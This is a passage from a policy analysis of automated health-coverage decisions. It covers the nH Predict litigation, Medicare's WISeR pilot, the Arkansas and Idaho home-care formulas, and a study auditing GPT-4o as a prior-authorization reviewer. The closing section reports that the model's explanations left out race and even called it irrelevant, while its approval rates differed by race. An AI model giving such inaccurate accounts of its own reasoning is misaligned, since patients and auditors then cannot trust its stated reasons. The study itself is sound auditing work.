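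A nursing home patient can't reproduce nH Predict's forecast because it depends on 6 million other people's records, whereas a lawyer in Michigan could reconstruct MiDAS's wage averaging by dividing one person's pay by 13. Even if UnitedHealth published the formula, an auditor would still need the records or a way to run test cases through the program. UnitedHealth could let auditors run test cases without releasing anyone's medical history. It could also publish how often coverage ended within a day of the forecast, which would require only a simple count.

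The public knows about the staff targets through internal documents and employees who spoke to STAT. The reporters also found that UnitedHealth used secret rules to keep some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from starting rehabilitation. Patients could understand such rules without advanced mathematics, but they can't challenge rules they don't know exist.

The lawsuit has already led UnitedHealth to explain nH Predict more fully. Tunheim wrote in the 2025 opinion that the company denied any use of nH Predict, perhaps as shorthand for denying that the program made coverage decisions. A year later, while arguing over which documents to release, UnitedHealth described what the program predicts, who uses it and how it helps set review dates.

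Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold the source code and data because they were not relevant to a contract claim, not because they were too complex to examine. A lawsuit about the program's accuracy might have led to their disclosure, but federal law had blocked most of the plaintiffs' other claims. The documents UnitedHealth produces go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public will see only what the parties later file openly. The 2026 docket already includes a joint request to keep some filings sealed.

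## Medicare's WISeR pilot: companies paid from the savings

The disputes over PxDx and nH Predict involve private insurers, which can save money by paying for less care. On January 1, 2026, the US government introduced a similar incentive in original Medicare, which it runs itself. In six states, private technology companies now review whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. They can use AI, and they earn a share of the money their reviews save Medicare.

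The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot through 2031. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with a different company, or vendor, in each. AARP, which represents older Americans, cites an estimate that the pilot applies to 6.4 million people, nearly one in five of those in original Medicare. Before the pilot, their doctors rarely needed prior authorization, or permission in advance. In 2023, it applied to less than 1% of original Medicare's spending on doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

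### Two routes to payment

*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 13 services. They include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that already had published coverage rules, were usually elective, and were common or expensive enough to be worth reviewing, according to its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). It left out emergency care. Wrongly approving these services can hurt patients as well as waste money, because an operation that does no good still carries risks.

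A doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treating the patient. If the vendor approves, Medicare will pay as long as the later claim is correct and meets Medicare's rules. The doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. That review can take weeks or months. Bair (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that long waits for payment could lead practices to demand deposits or stop offering a service, which would reduce access to care even if the vendor denies no claims.

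Software can approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. This requirement does not by itself prevent nominal reviews, which Cigna's doctors could complete in about a second. Even a careful reviewer could defer too readily to the software, a tendency called automation bias.

After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. However, no one can formally appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment anyway, sent Medicare a claim and had it denied. The doctor must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill has no practical way to appeal, so appeals will probably reveal even less about wrongful denials than they do in Medicare Advantage.

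### What one more denial is worth

A vendor's payment for each denial that stands depends on three numbers:

payment = vendor's share × average past payment × (1 − usual denial rate)

The average past payment is what Medicare paid in that region for claims that included the service. The last term removes savings that Medicare's ordinary claims contractors would have made anyway. If they used to deny 3% of claims for a service as medically unnecessary, CMS reduces the vendor's savings by 3%.

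The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the vendor's share of the savings at up to 20%, according to Courthouse News. At a 19.4% share, the vendor would earn $194 for denying a service that usually costs Medicare $1,000, and $3,880 for denying a $20,000 procedure. It earns nothing for an approval, although it still has to process the request.

CMS limits this incentive in several ways. A vendor receives only one payment if it denies the same request repeatedly within 120 days. It receives nothing if it later approves the request, and it must return the money if the doctor wins an appeal. But a vendor that returns the fee is no worse off than if it had approved the request at the start. And if a doctor with a valid request gives up, the denial counts as a saving under CMS's formula.

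CMS also reduces payments to vendors with low quality scores, which depend partly on audits of their decisions. EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that the reduction is only 5% to 10%. Whether that is enough depends on how many extra denials the vendor makes. Suppose a vendor correctly denies 2,000 requests worth $194 each and wrongly denies 500 valid ones. Doctors eventually get 300 of the valid requests approved and abandon the other 200.

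| | Denials that stand | Vendor's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct denials only | 2,000 | $388,000 |
| With wrongful denials, no reduction | 2,200 | $426,800 |
| With wrongful denials, 5% reduction | 2,200 | $405,460 |
| With wrongful denials, 10% reduction | 2,200 | $384,120 |

The vendor would still make a net gain of $17,460 from denying valid requests after a 5% reduction, but would have a net loss of $3,880 after a 10% reduction. If the audits missed the problem, the vendor would keep the whole $38,800. CMS can also withhold payments altogether or remove a vendor from the pilot.

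This example shows what the payment rules reward, not how vendors behave. The 20% share also gives vendors a weaker incentive to deny care than insurers that pay for care from their own funds, because those insurers keep the full saving from a denial.

### What the government records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. By mid-September it had published roughly 1,000 pages, as reported by Muoio (2026), in *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot*. A further release in October included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the replies:

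| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined about a month late, the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review, and it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
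| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal was still not working after a one-month extension | None in the release |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its "denial patterns" raised questions | None in the release |

CMS told Innovaccer to submit a plan to correct the problem and threatened to withhold payment. EFF names Virtix as the vendor that had to submit such a plan, so CMS may have demanded one from both.

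Vendors are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours. EFF reports that they missed this deadline for a significant number of requests in the first few months, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Washington's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and according to Hanson, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

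A doctor can wait longer than 72 hours for a decision even when the vendor meets that target. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the target applies only to the vendor. A request sent through one of Medicare's claims contractors can take longer, because the contractor forwards both the request and the decision. The contractor also issues a tracking number for each decision. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice* tells doctors that, on CMS's advice, the company sends out decisions before it has that number, to avoid delaying care. One Ohio provider complained of waiting more than a month and a half for a number while patients had surgery canceled.

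Some patients suffered because of the delays. Bill Curry, a cattle rancher in Oklahoma, had for several years driven two and a half hours every few months to get an injection for back pain. In February, Tahir reports, Curry made the trip and learned that the injection now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later to get the injection. A provider in Ohio described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited for approval to have a fractured vertebra repaired. These accounts come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how many patients suffered.

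### Denials, and a plan to approve everything

Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix denied more than it approved. By comparison, insurers' denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026).

A denial rate above 50% is a reason to investigate Virtix, but it doesn't show that the company applied the rules wrongly. CMS chose these services because it suspected that doctors overused them, whereas insurers' denial rates cover many routine requests. Doctors in the pilot also had little practice writing requests to Medicare, so many may have left out a required document.

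Figures for the other vendors are harder to find. *Tech "Doctors" Coming Soon*, a blog post by theblueyankee, attributes to the *Washington Post* figures for Texas, where Cohere Health reviews requests. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. If both percentages refer to the same requests, the physicians approved 22 of every 38 not approved at first, or 58%. That would suggest that the first step was a poor guide to the final decision. But the post does not explain whether software or a person did the first step, or whether the requesting doctors sent more information before the physicians' review.

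About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software would not be complete or fully tested in time. It blamed changing requirements and too little time to test the system with doctors. Since CMS would not delay the start, Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available".

Approving everything was a sensible fallback. It would have let some wasteful care through, as Medicare had done before the pilot, but no patient would have lost treatment because of unfinished software. Innovaccer would also have earned nothing from it. The records EFF describes do not show how long the company followed the plan. By March, Ohio providers were complaining about long waits, so either the automatic approvals had ended or the decisions were not reaching them. Several states have passed laws on whether to allow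 automatic approval in general.

In slides for Ohio doctors, Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) say that Innovaccer then opened a portal and a call center, trained more reviewers and "refined clinical criteria based on provider feedback". Innovaccer also reported a workload "substantially more" than it had projected. It changed the criteria even though vendors are supposed to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. A vendor still has to turn those rules into specific checks, and a mistake in a check would be a correlated error.

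CMS has also reduced the number of doctors who need approval. Doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80% were due for a one-year exemption, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). CMS had originally considered a 90% threshold.

### The fall in use

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records. They compared monthly use of the services in the six pilot states with use in the other states, from two years before the launch to six months after it. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, spinal steroid injections fell 15% relative to the trend in other states, and use of the pilot's other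 services fell about 20%.

The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. If doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back for some other reason, such as a shortage of specialists, use of these services would probably have fallen too. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the changes before any statistical adjustment:

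| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states | Researchers' finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% | 15% decline |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% | about 20% decline |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% | no significant change |

The last row supports, imperfectly, the conclusion that the pilot caused most of the fall. Use of the excluded services in the pilot states ended up about 7% lower than if it had followed the other states, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference was real and the same trend affected the services in the pilot, the pilot itself would have reduced use by roughly 9% for injections and 14% for the rest.

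The University of Minnesota describes the study as a comparison of patients in original Medicare, but Levin-Scherz says the counts include other patients. If Levin-Scherz is right, the effect on people in original Medicare was probably larger than the study found, because the pilot applied only to them.

The effect also shrank between the first and second quarters, from a reduction of about 21% to about 9% for injections and from 21% to 18% for other services. The university suggests that doctors were learning the requirements, that the early technical problems were easing, or both. Barnett, who is also a physician, said in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the extra work might bring "relatively little change in who gets care".

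Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the 15% drop meant that the pilot prevented only useless injections or that it stopped people in severe pain from getting treatment that Medicare covers. The rebound doesn't show which happened. Doctors may have learned to document needs that patients already had, which would mean that some of the patients who went without an injection in January qualified for one. Or some of the waste may have returned because doctors learned which phrases win approval.

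The drop also doesn't measure denials alone, because some doctors may have stopped recommending a treatment when they expected a denial or didn't want to do the paperwork. CMS's formula pays vendors only for requests they deny, so they earn nothing from this deterrence, even though it may account for much of Medicare's savings.

### AI, haste, pay and paperwork

The *JAMA* study compared the pilot with having no prior authorization, so its results combine the effects of the software, the rushed launch, the vendors' pay and the need to ask permission.

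Earlier programs suggest that requiring prior authorization could produce a drop of this size without the other three. CMS already required it for some outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatments. Spending on five of them fell 31%, from $51 million in the second half of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, though CMS attributes only part of that drop to the requirement.

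Medicare also tested prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, which many dialysis patients use. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* found that the program substantially reduced rides and lowered the total cost of care, with no sign of more hospitalizations. But unscheduled dialysis visits rose about 19%, which suggests that some patients had missed a regular session. WISeR might have a similar side effect, such as more painkiller prescriptions, which CMS says it may track.

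The rushed launch explains many of the problems described in the letters. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it, though doctors and a vendor had warned that this was too soon. Zyter's failure to send any decision letters and Innovaccer's missing portal would have delayed care even if doctors had made every decision without AI. These faults should become rarer with time, but a persistent rise in denials would be harder to blame on the launch.

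The effect of the vendors' pay is unknown because all six have the same kind of contract. CMS could test this by paying some vendors a fixed fee per review, which would remove the reward for a denial. Medicare already does something similar with the regional contractors that normally process its claims, paying them for the cost of their reviews.

To isolate the effect of AI, CMS could randomly assign requests to clinicians who either see the software's output or don't, with the same rules and pay for both groups. Innovaccer's plan to approve every request for several weeks might offer a more limited comparison. If the company did so, any fall in Ohio during those weeks came from doctors' reluctance to submit requests, not from denials.

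### The software's own error rate

CMS has not published an error rate for any vendor's software. In a June 2026 letter posted by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats complained that the agency had released no comprehensive data on the pilot. EFF's request covered any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented information. EFF notes on its page about the lawsuit that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the vendors trained them on.

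The software's role varies or is unclear. Innovaccer's slides mention AI that finds specific information in patients' charts. If it misses something, the clinician may not notice. A program that recommends a denial would influence the clinician more directly. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how often the software led them to the wrong decision.

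CMS cited thin evidence for AI when it designed the pilot. A Massachusetts insurer reported that an automated tool could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, which measures speed. In another pilot, a model closely matched a group of physicians' recommendations on surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. That is better evidence of accuracy, but it covers only one condition, and the vendors use different systems.

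CMS's audits of the vendors could provide some of the missing information, because they check decisions against Medicare's coverage rules. If the auditors also compared the software's output with the clinician's decision in each case, they could see how often the software was wrong and how often the clinician corrected it.

Bair, a physician at Wills Eye Hospital in Philadelphia, proposes that vendors disclose whether they use AI to extract information, sort requests or recommend decisions. Each denial would also come with a "denial trace", a structured record containing:

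- the Medicare coverage rule and the exact part of it that the request failed to meet
- the missing information, with examples of acceptable evidence
- whether the problem was missing paperwork, medical necessity or a requirement to try another treatment first
- any exceptions for the patient, such as having already tried that treatment without success
- a statement by the clinician who reviewed the request

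This would give doctors something they could act on, unlike the blank letters that CMS found in Washington. It would also help with correlated errors. If a vendor misread one rule, an auditor could find every denial that cited it and contact those patients without inspecting the software. The category for treatments the patient must try first would expose extra criteria like those the inspector general found in Medicare Advantage, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI.

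The weakest part of Bair's trace is the clinician's statement, which resembles the signature on Cigna's denials. Adding the software's recommendation and a log of the clinician's review would make the statement more useful. Because the trace covers only denials, it would miss wrongful approvals and patients whose doctors never requested approval.

### Congress and the December deadline

In the pilot, the vendor reviews the request, a claims contractor denies the claim and handles any appeal, and CMS sets the rules and supervises both. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the vendors, Hanson reports. GAO decided that the notice was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress but had not. The decision did not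 address whether the vendors' reviews were accurate.

Congress can vote to overturn such rules, but on July 16 the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal the pilot. The vote followed party lines, with Republicans in favor of keeping the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But in June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in original Medicare.

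Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center believe the pilot could save Medicare money. CMS has said it may add more services, regions and companies. EFF found that a June 2025 planning document listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. Some of these would need much faster decisions than a steroid injection does.

The committee's spending bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and the next spending bill could cut off the pilot's funding. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the program.

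## Checking a decision: home-care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho, and language models

Doctors and patients in the WISeR pilot have no way to test the vendors' software. Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho once had the same problem with the formulas their states used to decide how much home care Medicaid would pay for. Their lawyers went to court, obtained the formulas and found faults that the state agencies had missed. Anyone with a copy of a formula can re-run a case and check the answer, which isn't possible with a nurse's judgment. An outsider can also re-run a case through a language model, but may get a different answer each time.

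### Arkansas: from a nurse's judgment to a category

Medicaid pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as getting out of bed, washing and eating. In Arkansas, nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help to allow. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programs into one, called ARChoices, and began setting the hours with a formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The state also argued that the nurses' discretion had invited favoritism, though people in the program said the state had no evidence of this.

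A nurse still visited every year, but now entered answers to 286 questions into a computer, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. About 60 of the answers affected the result. The program scored them and followed a flowchart to put the person in a category with a standard number of care hours. The flowchart came from interRAI, an international nonprofit group of health researchers. Its research showed how much care one category needed relative to another, but the state chose the actual hours. A person's hours could therefore be cut because they were put in the wrong category or because the state gave that category fewer hours.

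Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, received 56 hours of help a week. In 2016 the program cut that by 43%, to 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. Seven other people later alleged in court that they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The state said that many people had gained hours, but critics said it could not produce figures for people who gained hours or people who lost them.

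Under the formula, nurses no longer set the hours, but they still used their judgment in answering the assessment questions. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, found that the same people sometimes got very different scores at different visits when their condition hadn't changed. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who leads interRAI, replied that studies suggest this rarely happens. For some people, a score of three instead of four on a single question meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. A nurse setting the hours directly could adjust them slightly for a small difference, but the formula could only keep a person in the same category or move them to another.

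### How the faults came out

When people asked their nurses about the cuts, the nurses said, "It's not me; it's the computer," according to De Liban. In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of two people in the program, Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. The lawyers knew the state was using some kind of computer system but learned about the formula only through the lawsuit.

At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment, and Fries went through the numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore Jacobs's hours.

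The company that ran the software had installed a version of the formula that ignored problems related to diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that this had reduced care for about 19% of people in the program. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the program had more than 7,000 people, so the error would have reduced care for at least 1,300 of them. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

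The company's president accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was an error. The diabetes problem is more debatable. New York used the same version of the formula, and Fries called the choice between versions marginal, although his report found that the version counting diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better.

Once the state knew about the cerebral palsy fault, it could search its records for everyone with that diagnosis and recalculate their hours. If a nurse had underestimated the needs of people with cerebral palsy, an auditor would have to reread that nurse's files and decide each case again, and would learn nothing about other nurses. But finding the people affected does not guarantee that they get anything back. In internal emails, Arkansas officials first suggested that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. One official later wrote that compensating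 them "feels like the right thing to do".

Appeals had not exposed either fault. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, only nine (less than 5%) won, most of them on procedural grounds with Legal Aid's help. But if the 196 were typical of people in the program, about 37 of them had lost hours because of the diabetes omission alone. Neither they nor the officials hearing their appeals could see how the software had reached its answer, so we can infer little about the formula's accuracy from the low reversal rate, just as we can infer little about accuracy from the high rates in Medicare Advantage.

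### What the Arkansas courts ordered

In November 2016 federal judge D. P. Marshall ruled that the state had not properly notified people about the change. He rejected the claim that the program lacked clear standards, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). The state began sending people a list of the answers that had changed since their last assessment and went back to using the formula.

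Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court, arguing that the department had adopted the formula without telling the public what it would change. In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the state from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. In May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

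The department responded with an emergency rule, and Griffen held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed that finding because the rule had not violated the order's express terms, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Justice Kemp wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" the order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The court dismissed the state's main appeal as moot because the state had by then adopted a new rule and Griffen had lifted the ban, according to Womack's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* (2019).

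In these rulings, the state lost because of how it had announced and adopted the formula. None of them decided whether the formula gave people the right number of hours, and the courts might have let the state use the same faulty code if it had followed the required procedure.

The lawsuits made the formula easier to challenge. A Legal Aid guide, *ARChoices*, lists many of the diagnoses, treatments and daily tasks that count, so that people can make sure the nurse records them. In Louisiana, which sorts people into the same kind of groups, the Department of Health tells them that if they show at a hearing that an answer was wrong, the state will recalculate the score or do a new assessment. The state will also raise the budget of anyone who shows that they would otherwise have to enter a nursing home, which helps people whose answers are right but whose category doesn't fit them.

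Other states still use similar tools. Upturn's *Calculated Need* compares the formulas that decide who qualifies for home care and finds that states count different questions and weight them differently, so the same answers could qualify a person in one state but not in another. Nebraska first used an interRAI assessment in 2021, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026). In 2025 it introduced one for people with developmental disabilities. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 of them had their funding reduced. Another 717 people gained access to services as the state worked through a long waiting list. These totals don't show whether the new assessments are more accurate than the old ones. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan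 with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a lawsuit seeking to stop the state from using the process until it is objective and meets constitutional standards.

### Idaho's spreadsheet

Idaho gives each adult in its program for people with developmental disabilities a yearly budget, which limits how much Medicaid will pay for their care. An assessor interviews the person and usually a relative or guardian, then enters the answers into a spreadsheet. US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation, which is a simple sum:

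budget = starting amount + or − a fixed amount for each answer

For one woman, K.C., the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. That brought the total to $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other answers.

A state employee had used statistical software to calculate these amounts from records of what people with similar needs had spent. Someone reading the spreadsheet could see that K.C.'s age had cost her $3,190.68, but would need those records to check whether that amount was justified.

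When Idaho revised the formula, many budgets fell sharply. One man's dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, and the state's assessor noted that reducing his services would make him less independent. Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer who represented him, wrote to ask the state how it had calculated the budgets. The state's lawyers replied that the method was a "trade secret", Eppink recounts in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs argued that federal Medicaid law required Idaho to open its method to public inspection.

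Thirteen people sued in 2012, in the case now called *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Within weeks, a judge ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel file. Officials testified that the revision had caused the cuts, but none could explain why it had cut particular people's budgets so severely, and each referred the lawyers to a colleague. The plaintiffs' team spent more than $40,000 on three experts and did over 2,000 hours of legal work to understand the formula, win the ruling and reach a settlement.

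### What was wrong with Idaho's data

The experts found that Idaho had built the formula from a small and unreliable part of its records:

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| Collected from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| Discarded as plainly wrong | about 1,300 |
| Had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems | 643 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Complete enough for the software to use | 733 |

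The state also found incomplete or impossible entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, wrote that the state had left out 66% of the records, but by these counts it left out 79%.

Idaho argued that the remaining sample of 733 records was still large enough. A sample that size could support useful estimates if the missing records resembled the others, but the state's own analyst found that the area around Caldwell was underrepresented because of a change in how it kept its database. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors made undiscovered ones likely.

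A program manager estimated that the formula gave about 15% of the program's roughly 3,600 people (about 540) a budget that might be too low. The analyst put the figure at up to 10% (about 360). The state replied that people on average spent less than their budgets allowed, but hundreds could still have had too little, because one person's unspent money does not pay for another's care.

Winmill also cited the state's earlier reviews, in which staff reconsidered some budgets and raised 62% of them. That rate may not hold for all budgets, just as a reversal rate on appeal may not hold for all decisions, but it shows that staff often disagreed with the formula. The state had since stopped offering these reviews.

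The state had never checked how many people got too little. It had the formula, the assessments and records of what people spent, so it could have tested a sample without outside help. The program manager testified that the department had always intended to run regular tests, but that its lawyers advised against them during the lawsuit that opened the formula to outsiders.

### The due process ruling

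The US Constitution requires a state to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property, which can include public benefits. To decide what is fair, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. In March 2016 Winmill ruled that Idaho's formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily.

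The appeal process could not make up for this. Staff could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but the state had not defined that phrase, and staff did not explain their refusals. Hearing officers had no power to raise a budget themselves. Almost 39% of the people in the program had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help them appeal.

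People also had trouble challenging the assessor's answers. Assessors filled in a copyrighted booklet and copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, where a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The booklet's publisher warned of lost sales and said people who knew the questions could prepare their answers. Winmill ruled that people needed the relevant pages to challenge a mistake, and that a court order could limit who else saw them. Re-running the formula would have caught an arithmetic error but not a score the assessor had copied incorrectly.

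Winmill ordered the state to plan how it would improve and regularly test the formula, define "health and safety", give people access to the booklet and make sure everyone had a suitable person to help them appeal. Unlike the Arkansas courts, Winmill had ruled on whether the formula itself was reliable.

Replacing the formula has proved much harder. Idaho agreed to develop a new system and chose another company's assessment, but the publisher refused to let people in the program see the manual, which Eppink notes was on sale for $130. The publisher withdrew from Idaho after the plaintiffs challenged the secrecy. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill found the state in contempt because it still had no replacement nine years after the ruling. He acknowledged that the state had made serious efforts and called part of its defense "a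 close call". In the meantime, people could keep an older budget if it was higher.

Secrecy caused more trouble than complexity in both states. An expert could check either formula once a court made the state explain it, whereas UnitedHealth has been able to withhold nH Predict's source code. But most people whose care a state cuts can't afford three experts. Finding a lawyer is also hard, and Eppink called it a "lucky coincidence" that the first clients found one with time to take the case.

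### Changing one fact at a time

A language model produces its answer from billions of numbers learned from text, and no single number corresponds to a coverage rule, so publishing them would not help a patient the way Idaho's spreadsheet did. However, an auditor can learn a lot by submitting a request to the model, changing one fact and submitting it again. For example, if the rules require that a course of physical therapy has already failed, deleting the record of it should turn an approval into a denial. Changing only the patient's race should not affect the answer.

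Because many models choose their words partly at random, the auditor has to run each version many times. The auditor needs about 400 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference between approval rates of 45% and 55%. A program can do that easily, but a similar test of human reviewers would need hundreds of nurses.

Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, used this method on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They told the model to act as a medical reviewer for an insurance company with limited resources, to be unbiased, and to explain its choice briefly. Each imaginary patient had the same tongue cancer and needed surgery to remove part of the tongue. The model had to approve one of two ways to repair the tongue. A free flap, which uses tissue and blood vessels from the forearm, costs more but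 can restore speech and swallowing better. A skin graft costs less and allows a faster recovery.

They varied the patient's age, sex and race and recorded how often the model approved the free flap in 100 runs:

| Patient's race or ethnicity | Men, 30 | Women, 30 | Men, 60 | Women, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 71% | 48% | 38% |
| White | 60% | 54% | 49% | 43% |
| Black | 30% | 36% | 44% | 34% |
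| Hispanic | 36% | 37% | 38% | 28% |

With 100 runs, each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points by chance. The gap between young white and Black men is far too large to be due to chance, but most of the differences between 60-year-old men are too small to interpret.

The researchers also compared zip codes and reported that the model favored patients from rich areas, but the individual results are less clear. The model approved the flap in 36% to 49% of runs for five high-income zip codes, and in 46% and 64% for two poor ones in Los Angeles. Only the three poor zip codes outside Los Angeles had low rates, from 17% to 28%. The model's stated reasons sometimes included how close the patient was to specialized care, so it may have responded to location more than to income.

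Other parts of the paper are hard to reconcile. It reports that wealthy Asian patients were more likely than other groups to get the flap, but its table gives them 40%, compared with 57% for wealthy Black patients. It also reports 19,900 queries, but 100 runs for each of the 38 patients listed would make only 3,800. The larger number is exactly 100 times the number of possible patient pairs within the study's four experiments, so it may count comparisons between patients, not separate decisions.

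### Accuracy and consistency

The researchers deliberately left out the details that a surgeon would use to choose, such as the size of the tumor, so either operation could have been reasonable. The results therefore show what influenced the model when the medical facts didn't settle the question, but they don't measure its accuracy.

The model was also inconsistent. For a 30-year-old white woman, it approved the flap in 54 runs and the graft in 46. If an insurer had submitted that request twice, it would have received two different answers about half the time. This resembles the noise researchers have found in human judgments, except that the model had no memory of its earlier answers and the request was identical each time.

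An insurer could make the model more consistent by setting it to always choose the most likely words, but this could make the disparity worse. The model approved the flap for young white men in 60% of runs and for young Black men in 30%. If it always gave the more likely answer, it might approve the flap for every young white man and no young Black man.

More medical detail helped considerably. When the researchers described the expected wound and added that a free flap should give better results, the model approved the flap in at least 98% of runs for every combination of age, sex, race and social status they tested. Its decisions could therefore vary little between runs or by race. But the added text nearly gave away the answer, so the improvement might be smaller for a request that required more judgment.

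Some differences remained even then. The model approved the flap in every run for patients who didn't smoke, drink heavily or use illegal drugs, but in 90% of runs for smokers, 77% for heavy drinkers and 60% for drug users. Smoking can affect healing, so these differences aren't necessarily bias. To tell, an auditor would need a medical judgment about how much each habit should matter.

The researchers used a general-purpose model without any insurer's rules or training, so their percentages don't apply to the products insurers use, and newer models may do better or worse. The direction of a bias can also change with the task. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Omar and colleagues, in which language models recommended invasive treatment more often for Black patients. An insurer therefore has to test its own model on the decisions it will make.

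### Reasons that leave out race

GPT-4o's explanations did not reveal the disparity. Wu and colleagues found that the explanations sometimes mentioned age but consistently left out race and sex. The reasons for choosing the flap were better function and appearance, and the reasons for choosing the graft were faster recovery or lower cost to the insurer. In several cases, the explanations described race or social status as irrelevant, even though the approval rates differed. They also gave poor wound healing as a reason for the graft in some smokers and drinkers and for the flap in others.

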